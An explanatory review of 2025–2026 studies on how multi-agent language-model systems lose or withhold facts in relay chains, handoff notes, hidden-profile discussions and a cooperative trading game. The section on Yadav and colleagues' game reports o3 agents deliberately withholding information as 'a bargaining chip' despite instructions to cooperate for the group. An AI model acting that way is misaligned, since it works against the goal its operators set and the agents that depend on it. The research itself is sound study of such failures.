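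Restrictive instructions help protect facts. Mohamed and colleagues compared three prompts for their translation chains, using 30 news articles and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The simplest prompt only told the model to translate. The standard prompt also asked it to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the original but did not stop the losses. In a separate test, chains of models told to rephrase articles while preserving their full meaning still drifted, and they drifted fastest when three different models took turns.

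*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, includes a larger test of a single instruction. The team reran an earlier telephone game, in which 15 agents passed a message along in their own words, with a GPT-3.5 model from January 2024 and three versions of the prompt. One told the agents to relay the message "as accurately as possible", one only told them to relay it, and one told them to be as inaccurate as possible. The team ran each version five times on each of 20 texts, which gave 100 chains per version. They scored every message by its similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical.

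Similarity fell faster without the request for accuracy. The gap between the two versions grew by about 0.011 per transmission, which would add up to roughly 0.15 over the whole chain, and is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$). The difference between the plain version and the deliberately inaccurate one was not significant ($p = 0.079$), but this doesn't show that the two were alike. The estimated difference was larger, at 0.044, but much less certain.

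The audit presents this result as a warning because it examines whether such simulations tell us anything about people. A chain that stays faithful because the experimenter ordered it to is little evidence of how rumours change. For someone building an agent group, the same result is encouraging, since a few extra words made the relays more faithful. Those words changed the instruction the agents were following. The team tested paraphrases in two of its other experiments, on fake news and the growth of social networks, and the main findings held, but it did not test them in the telephone game. The result therefore shows that asking for accuracy helped GPT-3.5, but not whether two equivalent requests would have helped equally.

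### Message formats and the relaying model

GPT-3.5 and the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models in the translation chains are weak by current standards. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, shows how much that matters. Each test began with a short brief containing twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a delivery, such as the owner of a ticket, a port number and a deadline. The first agent read the brief and wrote it out again in full. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message and did the same, for six relays in total. Zeng compared five formats:

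- free prose
- prose with a precision instruction, to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a common layout for structured data, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "constraints"
- triples, in which each line gives a subject, a relation and an object
- key–value lines, with a label for each fact

The relaying agents ran on either DeepSeek-v4-flash, which Zeng used in June 2026, or a version of Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion parameters. To score a message, DeepSeek read it without the original brief and answered twelve questions. Software then compared the answers with the facts it had used to generate the brief. DeepSeek answered the questions for both sets of chains, so a weaker reader could not explain a difference between them.

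| Format | DeepSeek: facts correct after six relays | Qwen: points lost between the first and sixth relay |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Prose with a precision instruction | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key–value lines | 97.7% | 14.2 |

DeepSeek lost almost nothing in any format. Qwen ended with 82% of the facts correct in the best format, precise prose, and 61% in the worst, triples, a gap of 20.5 points. The standard deviation across formats was 8.7 times as large for Qwen as for DeepSeek.

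The small model had trouble sorting a brief into JSON's fixed headings, so after one relay it had kept only 80% of the facts in JSON, compared with 96% in precise prose. It lost very few facts in JSON after that, and JSON rose from fourth place at the first relay to second at the sixth. This may be because fixed headings give each fact a stable place that survives copying. However, Zeng tested only one layout with fixed headings, so the advantage could also come from the model's familiarity with JSON.

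$r^k$ also predicts the JSON result poorly. With $r = 0.80$ from the first relay, the predicted share of facts surviving six relays is 26% ($0.80^6$). About 75% survived, because most of the loss happened once, when the first agent converted the brief.

The two kinds of prose differ only by the precision instruction, so comparing them is the most useful way to see how much prompts matter. With DeepSeek, the instruction raised the score by only 0.2 of a point after six relays, because the model already copied faithfully when the prompt asked for a complete handoff. With Qwen, it raised survival from 71% to 82% on a stricter count of whether each fact's exact wording was still in the message.

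Zeng also tested whether agents relay facts less accurately when they have another task to do. In one version, each DeepSeek agent first had to decide which item in the brief was the most urgent. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but accuracy after six relays changed by less than two points in every format. Zeng did not run this test on the small model.

In a further test on Qwen, Zeng replaced one correct name with a wrong one after the third relay. Three relays later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived at about the same rate. None of the formats corrected the error, as expected, because nothing else in the message revealed the right name. There was no clear sign that the error damaged the other eleven facts, although a loss of up to 13 points remains possible for free prose.

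The two models differ in maker, size and technical set-up, so the contrast can't show which of these is responsible. A partial rerun on another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, produced a pattern similar to DeepSeek's. More important for practice, every agent's task was to reproduce the whole brief, whereas agents in real systems usually have to shorten what they pass on and often pass on conclusions they have reached themselves.

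### Notes written from earlier notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested that harder kind of handoff in November 2026, on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, two of the four lamps on the screen show how the player must set two dials, and the game ends if the player presses a button and then takes too long. Scores range from 0 to 5. Agents that knew nothing averaged at most 2.21 across the games. With a note from the designer that stated all the rules in 300 characters, every model averaged at least 4.61. The models could therefore play well from a short note.

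In the main test, eight agents formed a chain. Each played the game once and wrote a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent, which played by the same rules from a different starting position. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. All six models did worse in the chain. Over the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 alone, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 alone.

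Liu then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chain had lost the most.

| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard request for a 300-character note | 1.65 |
| Request to revise the inherited note | 1.98 |
| Request for a list of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 |
| Standard request, but with room for 1,500 characters | 3.83 |
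| Standard request, 300 characters, and the writer can read the record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| No notes; each agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent plays every round and remembers everything | 4.24 |

Rewording the request changed the score by at most a third of a point. Letting the writer see the full record added 1.82 points, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and list unexplained observations scored slightly lower than the standard request (3.49 against 3.83). Handing over to a new agent did no harm by itself, as the last two rows show.

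The results from the ten games overstate the effect, because Liu picked those games for their large losses, some of which will have been due to chance. Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost in the chain. The benefit also depends on the model. On its own ten worst games, GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of its loss this way, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 40%.

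Liu argues that information is lost because an agent can write down only what it has worked out. Some rules become clear only when a player compares several rounds. An agent that has played one round sees an odd event, does not know that it matters, and leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with anything. Rewording the request can't restore an observation that is missing from the writer's own input. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two rounds.

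Liu tried the three alternative requests on a single model, and they changed the instructions rather than paraphrasing them, so the results do not directly measure the effect of paraphrasing. All three were sensible attempts to improve the prompt, but they achieved far less than changing what the writer could read.

When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. At 89% per note, $r^k$ gives a rule in the first note a 44% chance of reaching the eighth. But each agent also learned from its own round and added a missing rule about 14% of the time, so the notes did not get steadily worse. If $x$ is the share of rules that a note states correctly, gains and losses balance when $0.11x = 0.14(1-x)$, or $x = 0.56$. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this share rose from 30% after the first round to 50% by the fifth, and then stayed there.

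Mistakes were rare in these notes but often persisted. When GPT-6.1 Sol inherited a false rule, it repeated the rule in its own note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time, even though it had just played the game.

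## Whether agents volunteer what only they know

The agents in Zeng's relay chains passed on a whole brief because their prompt told them to, and the note-writers in Liu's games knew that a successor would depend on them. In an open discussion, agents have no such instruction, and each decides for itself what is worth mentioning.

Li and colleagues tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles (tasks in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option). They wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments on people, and used GPT-4.1 to generate another 200. They kept the 57 of these that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own. Seven of the 65 tasks are for three agents and the rest are for four.

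They then ran 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family from August 2025, ten times on each task. On average, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Nearly every task has three options, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. Discussion did improve accuracy, which started between 8% and 22%, depending on the model, because the facts they all shared led most agents to a wrong option.

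The benefit of discussion varied widely by model. It raised the score of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro from 21.7% to 67.1%, compared with a full-information score of 98.1%. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its own full-information score. A model's ability to solve the task when given all the facts therefore poorly predicts whether its agents will share those facts. Li and colleagues noticed that Gemini-2.5-Pro agents remarked on unfamiliar information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts. Agents on weaker models tended to agree before they had shared their private facts.

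### An evacuation, fact by fact

The dam comes from one of the handmade tasks, in which four community leaders have to move a village to West City, East Town or North Hill before the rain returns. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, that a mudslide has blocked the trails, and that North Hill has a school without much privacy. Based on these seven facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't.

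| Agent | Private fact | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. | The bridge is still usable. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. | The river will rise, by an unknown amount. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. | Little; perhaps that the tunnel is open. |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. | There is a fire, in an unknown place. |

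The first two facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood. The other two mean that the fire has closed the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway. No single fact settles the choice, and agent 1's even seems to favor West City. An agent that sincerely reported whatever seemed relevant to the choice could therefore leave out its private fact. To see why the fact was worth mentioning, the agent would have to consider that another agent might hold the fact that completes it.

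The default prompt gives agents little reason to volunteer what only they know. It contains the scenario, the agent's eight facts in random order, and a request to keep each message to one or two sentences, without indicating that any of the facts is private. The scenario may even encourage early agreement. The version that Li and colleagues print in full offers each participant $1 for the right choice and another $1 if everyone else also chooses correctly, and it describes coordination as critical.

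A task like this is also easy to fail, because the group needs several facts at once, and the chances of each being shared multiply as they do along a relay chain. If each of four necessary facts independently has a 70% chance of being shared, the chance that all four are shared is only 24%. With seven agents and seven necessary facts, it is 8%. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to gain less from discussion in larger groups. The gain was 34.8 points with three agents, 25.0 with four, 6.4 with five, 19.7 with six and 0.6 with seven. The decline was uneven, though, and each of the larger sizes had only five tasks of its own.

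### Changing the tone and changing the instruction

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the discussion by changing the prompt. They used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) on three tasks, where its default score was 23.3% and its full-information score was 73.3%. In the table, "agents correct" is the share of agents that chose the right option after discussion, and "groups correct" is the share of groups in which more than half of the agents did.

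| Change to the prompt | Kind of change | Agents correct | Groups correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cooperative | Tone | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Cooperative | Tone | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Constructive | Tone | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Conflictual | Tone | 1.7% | 0% |
| Very conflictual | Tone | 25.8% | 0% |
| Reason step by step | Changed instruction | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| The agents' information differs | Changed instruction | 36.7% | 36.7% |
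| Share all information | Changed instruction | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The three friendly tones scored within about four points of each other and of the default. Under the "conflictual" tone, almost no answers were correct. The "very conflictual" tone appears to do better than any of the friendly tones, but no group reached a correct majority under it. Agents that have to disagree will spread over the options, and about one in four chose the right one, so the higher score is weak evidence about whether they shared their private facts.

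Only the last two additions improved matters clearly, and both tell the agent something new. The order to share everything closed about half of the gap between the default and the full-information score:

$$\frac{0.467 - 0.233}{0.733 - 0.233} \approx 0.47.$$

Just telling agents that their information differs closed about 27% of the gap. None of the eight additions paraphrases the default prompt, so the comparison does not measure sensitivity to wording in the strict sense. The closest test of that is the three friendly tones, where wording made almost no difference.

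The rest of the prompt may explain why an explicit order to share everything recovered only half the gap. Li and colleagues' template places extra instructions straight after the limit of one or two sentences per message. If they left that limit in place, an agent with eight facts had to fit them into two sentences or spread them over several turns, by which time the others might have settled on an answer. An experiment without the limit could test this.

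The samples are also small. If each prompt was run ten times on each of three tasks, as in the main test, then 23.3% and 46.7% are 7 and 14 groups out of 30. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, and the small differences among the friendly tones are not evidence that one works better than another.

The standard prompt for the hidden-profile task in *CollabSim* (2026), a test bed for collaboration among agents, includes a warning that other participants may have information "unavailable to you" and a goal to be reached through information sharing. This prompt is closer to the HiddenBench condition that scored 36.7% than to the one that scored 23.3%. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared as measures of the model alone.

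### Where the facts go missing

A group can fail because its agents withhold facts, or because they share the facts and then draw the wrong conclusion. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues had each agent disclose all its information in the first round, before discussion. The agents could nearly always use the facts once they were in the transcript. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 96.7%. The version of the study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports a similar rise, from 3.7% to 92.6%.

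Forgetting didn't explain the failures either. When an extra agent summarised the disclosed information after every round, the groups scored only 10.0%, since a summary can't include what nobody mentioned. The conference version adds a two-stage protocol, in which the agents exchange information before they consider the decision, and this raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0%. A similar rule helped the human groups that Nicholson and colleagues describe.

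Groups of GPT-4.1 agents that were forced to disclose their facts scored 96.7%, well above the 73.3% of a single agent with all the facts, so the single-agent score was not a true ceiling. Measured against 96.7%, telling the same model to share everything on the same tasks recovered only about a third of what the groups had lost by staying silent.

A later study, *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), found the same failure to volunteer information in other models. It ran the HiddenBench tasks on two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model held 195 discussions. A fresh copy of the model then made the decision from the transcript, from no notes, or from the full list of facts.

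| Model | Decision from the transcript | From no notes | From all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 33.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.6% | 35.9% | 89.7% |

For all three models, reading the discussion led to worse decisions than reading nothing. The transcripts mostly repeated the misleading side of the case. In the DeepSeek discussions, software found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. That figure surely understates disclosure, because the software matched strings of text and would miss a fact that an agent paraphrased. But the decisions, which don't depend on that matching, also indicate that agents shared little of what only they knew.

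Imel and colleagues also tried changing the instruction to ask agents to state their evidence before recommending an option. This raised the accuracy of decisions from Llama's transcripts by 30.8 points, and by 25.1 points in a repeat with new random seeds. They detected no change for Qwen, a model of similar size and age.

Their results also suggest that asking agents to share everything is not ideal. When every agent followed a script that stated all its facts, and the deciding model then saw only the private ones, Qwen scored 91.3%. This was 21.5 points higher than when it saw all the facts, because the common ones kept leading it to the wrong option. An agent would help most by stating the fact that the others lack. In HiddenBench, it cannot know which fact that is until someone else speaks, and it would then have to notice that nobody has mentioned one of its own.

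On other kinds of task, agents share information readily but still fail. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a slice of a computation, such as part of a list of numbers whose maximum the group had to find. The best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. Its agents exchanged messages actively. On the easiest tasks, they scored 88.0% for partial credit but only 62.0% for correct answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often had enough information but could not combine it. Partial credit measures how close the answers came, so it is indirect evidence of what information the agents had received. Still, the difference from HiddenBench makes sense, because an agent that holds a tenth of a list can see that its data are incomplete and that the others need its numbers, while Agent 1 on the riverbank has no such cue.

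Silence also does less harm on ordinary questions than on hidden profiles. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided accurate background information among agents and measured how much of the full picture the group could reconstruct and whether it answered the question correctly. Compared with a system that had the complete information, reconstruction fell by about 34% in both reported settings, while accuracy fell by 7% in one and 12% in the other. Many questions need only some of the facts, so a group can answer correctly while much of what its members know stays private. In HiddenBench's tasks the private facts are decisive, so its low scores describe the cases where silence does the most harm.

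### One agent told to disagree

As another remedy, Li and colleagues prompted only one of the four GPT-4.1 agents to take an adversarial, dissenting stance. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, slightly higher than with the order to share everything. It was 34.2% with two dissenters and 24.2% with three.

Part of the gain from adding a dissenter was present before the agents shared anything. Subtracting the reported improvement from each final score gives the accuracy before discussion, which was 0.8% for the default group and 10.0% for the group with one dissenter. When all four agents were adversarial, it was 34.2%, about what blind guessing would give. A contrary agent apparently avoids the obvious option even before discussion, and in a hidden profile that option is wrong by design. Discussion added 39.2 points with one dissenter and 22.5 without, so it accounts for about 17 of the 26 extra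 points. The other nine could become a loss in a task where the obvious answer is right.

The conference version repeated the experiment with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and a dissenting agent lowered the score, possibly because Gemini agents did not need one. Li and colleagues say the best models already disagree in a reasoned way, so an agent told to object may have hindered a discussion that was already working. An operator who adopted this instruction because of the GPT-4.1 result would have made a Gemini group perform worse.

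### Baselines that do not match

To compare these remedies, one has to know what the groups score without them, but HiddenBench gives widely different baselines for the same model. Gemini-2.5-Flash has a baseline of 88.9% in one table of the conference version and 17.3% in another, and it scored 55.0% over all 65 tasks. GPT-4.1's default score is 23.3% in the prompt comparison and 3.7% in the published disclosure test, while its results for three- and four-agent tasks imply about 34% over the whole benchmark.

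One reason is that the tables cover different sets of tasks, three for the 88.9% and 18 for the 17.3%. But the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the three are among the 18, they alone contribute $3 \times 0.889 / 18$, or 14.8 points, to the average. The other 15 tasks would then have to average about 3%, though the model scored 55.0% over the full set.

Discussion length could be another reason the baselines differ between Li and colleagues' tables. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% on the three tasks after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. The baseline in the prompt comparison is also 23.3%, so it apparently comes from the fifteen-round discussions. Imel and colleagues, by contrast, describe the benchmark's exchange as two rounds of messages. If some of the tables come from short discussions and others from long ones, that alone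 would make their baselines differ. Li and colleagues do not say what else changed between the tables, so this remains a guess.

Forced disclosure raised GPT-4.1 above 90% from either of its two published baselines, so the difference between those baselines casts little doubt on that result. It casts more doubt on the prompt comparison. The largest gain there, 23 points, is about the size of the gap between the baselines, so a different choice of tasks or rounds could matter as much as the best instruction did. The ranking of the prompts is reasonable evidence about GPT-4.1 on three tasks, but it would be risky to apply the percentages to another model or a longer list of tasks.

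### A stronger model with the same prompts

All the models in HiddenBench's main test are now old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a larger test on more recent ones. Groups of four agents faced hidden profiles with two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if the right option won a majority of its votes.

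Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent running on any of those models was nearly perfect when given all the facts. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a correct majority 31% of the time (5 cases in 16), so most of the weaker groups gained little or nothing from what their members knew. With 400 episodes per model, chance can account for a difference of several points, but not for the 49-point gap between Mythos 5 and the next-best model.

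Anthropic did not vary the wording of the prompts in this test, so the jump to 85% is a difference between models. It is about twice as large as the gain GPT-4.1 made when told to share everything, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. If the model is good enough, a group of agents can pool most of its private facts without a change of prompt. A better instruction might still have helped the weaker models.

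Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do better at these tasks, but Li and colleagues found no reliable link between intelligence and success among the models of 2025. Both could be right if the ability appears only in the strongest models. The votes alone don't show what Mythos 5 did better. An agent must recognise that its private fact is pivotal, and the others must then trust that fact over an apparent consensus. The weaker groups could have failed at either step.

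### Choosing which facts to send

A direct way to study disclosure is to check which facts appear in the agents' messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) did this in November 2026 with two sizes of Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters) and a small Gemma 4 model. The agents chose facts by number, and software copied those facts into the message so that no agent could garble them. The messages in each case could total at most 64 tokens.

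In one task, the first agent knew what connector, capacity and temperature rating a customer had ordered, and the second knew what the product offered. Both also held irrelevant details, such as the colour of a folder. When each agent picked its facts independently, the groups running on either Qwen model judged all 60 cases correctly, and those running on Gemma misjudged one. The agents evidently had no trouble telling which facts were relevant. Crucially, an agent in the evacuation task can't judge whether its fact is relevant without knowing another agent's.

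The same agents did worse when they took turns. The smaller Qwen fell to 50 correct answers out of 60 and the larger to 53. Every wrong answer followed a discussion that left out a necessary fact, and the same model got each of those cases right when it had all the facts. Chu and Shen traced the omissions to the prompt. The first speaker's share of the 64 tokens was 21, and its prompt included advice to send at most two facts. The speaker's three relevant facts would have taken only 19 tokens. It usually dropped the temperature requirement, which was absent from 46 of the smaller model's 60 transcripts and 40 of the larger one's.

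This is a clear case of a prompt's content causing agents to withhold information. The advice was a cautious estimate based on the single fact that took the most tokens, and the agents followed it. Agents that chose independently had 32 tokens each and advice to send up to four facts. Chu and Shen did not rerun the discussion with only the advice corrected, so the extra tokens may also have helped, but the first speaker already had enough tokens.

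Agents can also volunteer a conclusion instead of the fact behind it. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors the customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only its estimate of the probability that they match, both will correctly say 50%, and the group learns nothing. Naming the connectors would settle the question. On the 60 product cases, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probability estimates with the best available formula and got 44 right answers, compared with 60 when a fixed rule passed on the underlying facts. The Qwen agents' estimates were exact, so the entire loss came from sending estimates instead of facts. Hidden-profile discussions in which agents trade recommendations have the same weakness.

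In Chu and Shen's hardest selection task, one agent held a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries and the other knew which error code had come up. The agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. A fixed rule that filled the message with seven entries delivered the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The agents' prompt advised sending at most five. The larger Qwen model sent 4.9 on average and delivered the right entry 19 times, while the smaller one sent 2.8 and delivered it 10 times.

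Those are the results one would expect from sending entries at random. If an agent sends $n$ entries, and half the manuals have 16 entries and half have 64, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{16} + \frac{n}{64}\right),$$

which gives 19% for $n = 4.9$ and 11% for $n = 2.8$. The agents did not choose badly, because there was no basis for choosing. They simply sent less than would fit, the larger model because it kept to the advice and the smaller one for some further reason of its own.

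The difficulty disappeared for both Qwen models when the agent with the error code spoke first. The agent with the manual could then send the matching entry, and the groups answered all 100 cases correctly within the same 64 tokens. Gemma did not benefit. In 32 of its 50 cases the code never reached the other agent, in 31 of them because the agent with the code sent an empty message. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the matching entry arrived.

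## Requesting, answering and looking up information

In the repair-manual task, the agent with the manual could pick the right entry once its partner had told it the error code. An agent that requests a fact likewise tells the holder what it needs, so the holder doesn't have to guess what is relevant. With a shared store, an agent can look a fact up without waiting for an answer. Groups still lose facts with both requests and shared stores.

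### A game in which helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which ten agents work for an invented company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own share. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A public directory lists who holds what. The game lasts 20 rounds, and on its turn an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Agents can request and send pieces without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy.

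An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, so sending a piece to another agent does not change the sender's own earnings. But every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole group and to cooperate with the others, so an agent that follows them should answer every request.

The best policy is simple: request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Answers to a request arrive before the agent's next turn, so each task takes two rounds, and the group can finish about

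$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ tasks} \times \frac{20 \text{ rounds}}{2} = 200 \text{ tasks}.$$

A program that followed this policy finished 204 on average, slightly more because copies spread during the game and agents gradually had less to ask for. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

They tested eight models from 2025, running each condition five times with all ten agents on the same model. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece from its holders each round, and the agents only had to answer and submit. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The response rate in the last column is the number of truthful answers as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces that nobody requested.

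| Model | Baseline, % of ceiling | Requests automated | Answers automated | Baseline response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9% |
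| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0% |

OpenAI's o3 finished a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between task completion and a public rating of general ability. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

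Yadav and colleagues read a low score with automated requests as a failure to cooperate, since the agents knew exactly what the others needed. They read a low score with automated answers as a sign that the agents asked badly or failed to submit. Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly has the second problem, since its groups reached 86.4% when software made the requests and 25.6% when they had to make their own. By the same reasoning, o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini withhold information. The summary for general readers that accompanies *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning goes further and says that many of the models refused to help.

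### Withholding or overload

The o3-mini group finished about 103 tasks at baseline but 35 when software made the requests instead of the agents. Unwillingness to share is unlikely to explain this drop, because the agents answered 94.6% of requests at baseline.

Their response rate did fall under automated requests, to 76.5%, but this is too small a change to explain the result. Suppose that agents ignored requests at random and that the software repeated each unanswered request in the next round. If all four pieces of a task are missing, the average number of rounds until the last one arrives is

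$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left[1-\left(1-0.235^{k}\right)^{4}\right] \approx 1.9,$$

compared with 1 when every request succeeds. A task would take about 2.9 rounds instead of 2, and the group would still reach roughly 68% of the ceiling. It reached 17%. Persistent refusals could do more damage than random ones, since a single missing piece blocks a task. But the software would then repeat the blocked requests round after round, which should push the response rate well below 76.5%.

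The agents may have sent more answers with automated requests than at baseline. Multiplying the average number of messages per task by the number of tasks gives about 450 messages per run at baseline and 815 with automated requests. If the response rates apply to those totals, about 220 of the messages were answers at baseline and about 350 with automated requests. These estimates are rough because message counts varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the agents did not stop sharing information.

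With automated requests, the agents also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, compared with 95.4% at baseline and 100% when software did the answering. Overload could explain why agents fail to submit their own completed tasks, which a refusal to share can't. At the start of a run, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces its two tasks require, so the software sends each agent requests for about seven pieces per turn and repeats any that go unanswered. An agent that spends its turn on this queue may neglect its own tasks, or send the same piece twice and miss another. Stronger models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro coped with the same queue.

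The agents' private notes also do not support the idea that o3-mini deliberately withheld information. Yadav and colleagues had each agent write down its reasoning every round and searched 8,807 of these notes for mentions of withholding or bargaining. They found them in 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 39.3% of o3's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything. The 39.3% may be somewhat high because the search counted every use of "leverage", which can simply mean "use". Deliberate withholding is still a reasonable explanation for much of o3's result.

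The published measurements leave some doubt about all of this. An appendix gives o3-mini a baseline response rate of 70.5% instead of 94.6%, for what appear to be the same runs. If 70.5% is right, automating the requests didn't reduce the agents' willingness to answer at all. The appendix also reports that with 20 agents, o3-mini submitted only 46.8% of its completable tasks. This apparent drop is probably due to a change of definition rather than overload, because 46.8% is the 187 tasks that the group finished divided by the roughly 400 that were possible, and the other models' figures for 20 agents follow the same formula.

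The evidence therefore favours overload as the explanation for o3-mini's results, but doesn't prove it. An experimenter could test this by limiting how many automated requests an agent sees per turn. If the group's output then recovered, the cause was overload rather than unwillingness to share.

### Instructions, a bonus and hidden earnings

Yadav and colleagues next tried three ways to improve the groups' results. The first added an "optimal policy" to the prompt, which told agents to request everything they needed from the agents that had it, send information to agents that requested it, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 per piece of information, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier notes, and the board showing each agent's earnings. The table gives the results as percentages of the ceiling.

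| Model | Baseline | Step-by-step policy (changed instruction) | Bonus (changed incentive) | Earnings and notes hidden (changed view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 61.7 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 81.6 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 | 31.6 |
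| o3 | 16.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 12.4 |

Only the first of these changes the agents' instructions without changing the game. It is not a paraphrase of the standard prompt, but it is closer to one than it may seem. The standard prompt already says that an agent must request information to get it, and that it should use the send command when another agent requests a piece it holds. Much of the added policy repeats this as direct orders. The new parts are that agents should ask for *all* they need and submit *as soon as* they can. Yet GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled their output with the policy, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, which already followed something like it, barely changed.

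Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions with explicit steps help models that lack competence, and that a bonus helps models that lack cooperation. This fits o3, which gained far more from the bonus, but not GPT-5-mini. With automated answers, GPT-5-mini's groups reached 95.3%, so they were competent at asking and submitting, yet they gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. GPT-4.1-mini, the least competent of the eight models, remained below 10% with the instructions. An agent may withhold information because it misunderstands what "cooperate" requires in this game, and in that case clearer instructions can have the same effect as an incentive.

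Hiding information helped the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' earnings makes some agents competitive. That is plausible, but the same edit deleted each agent's earlier notes, so the experiment can't show which deletion mattered.

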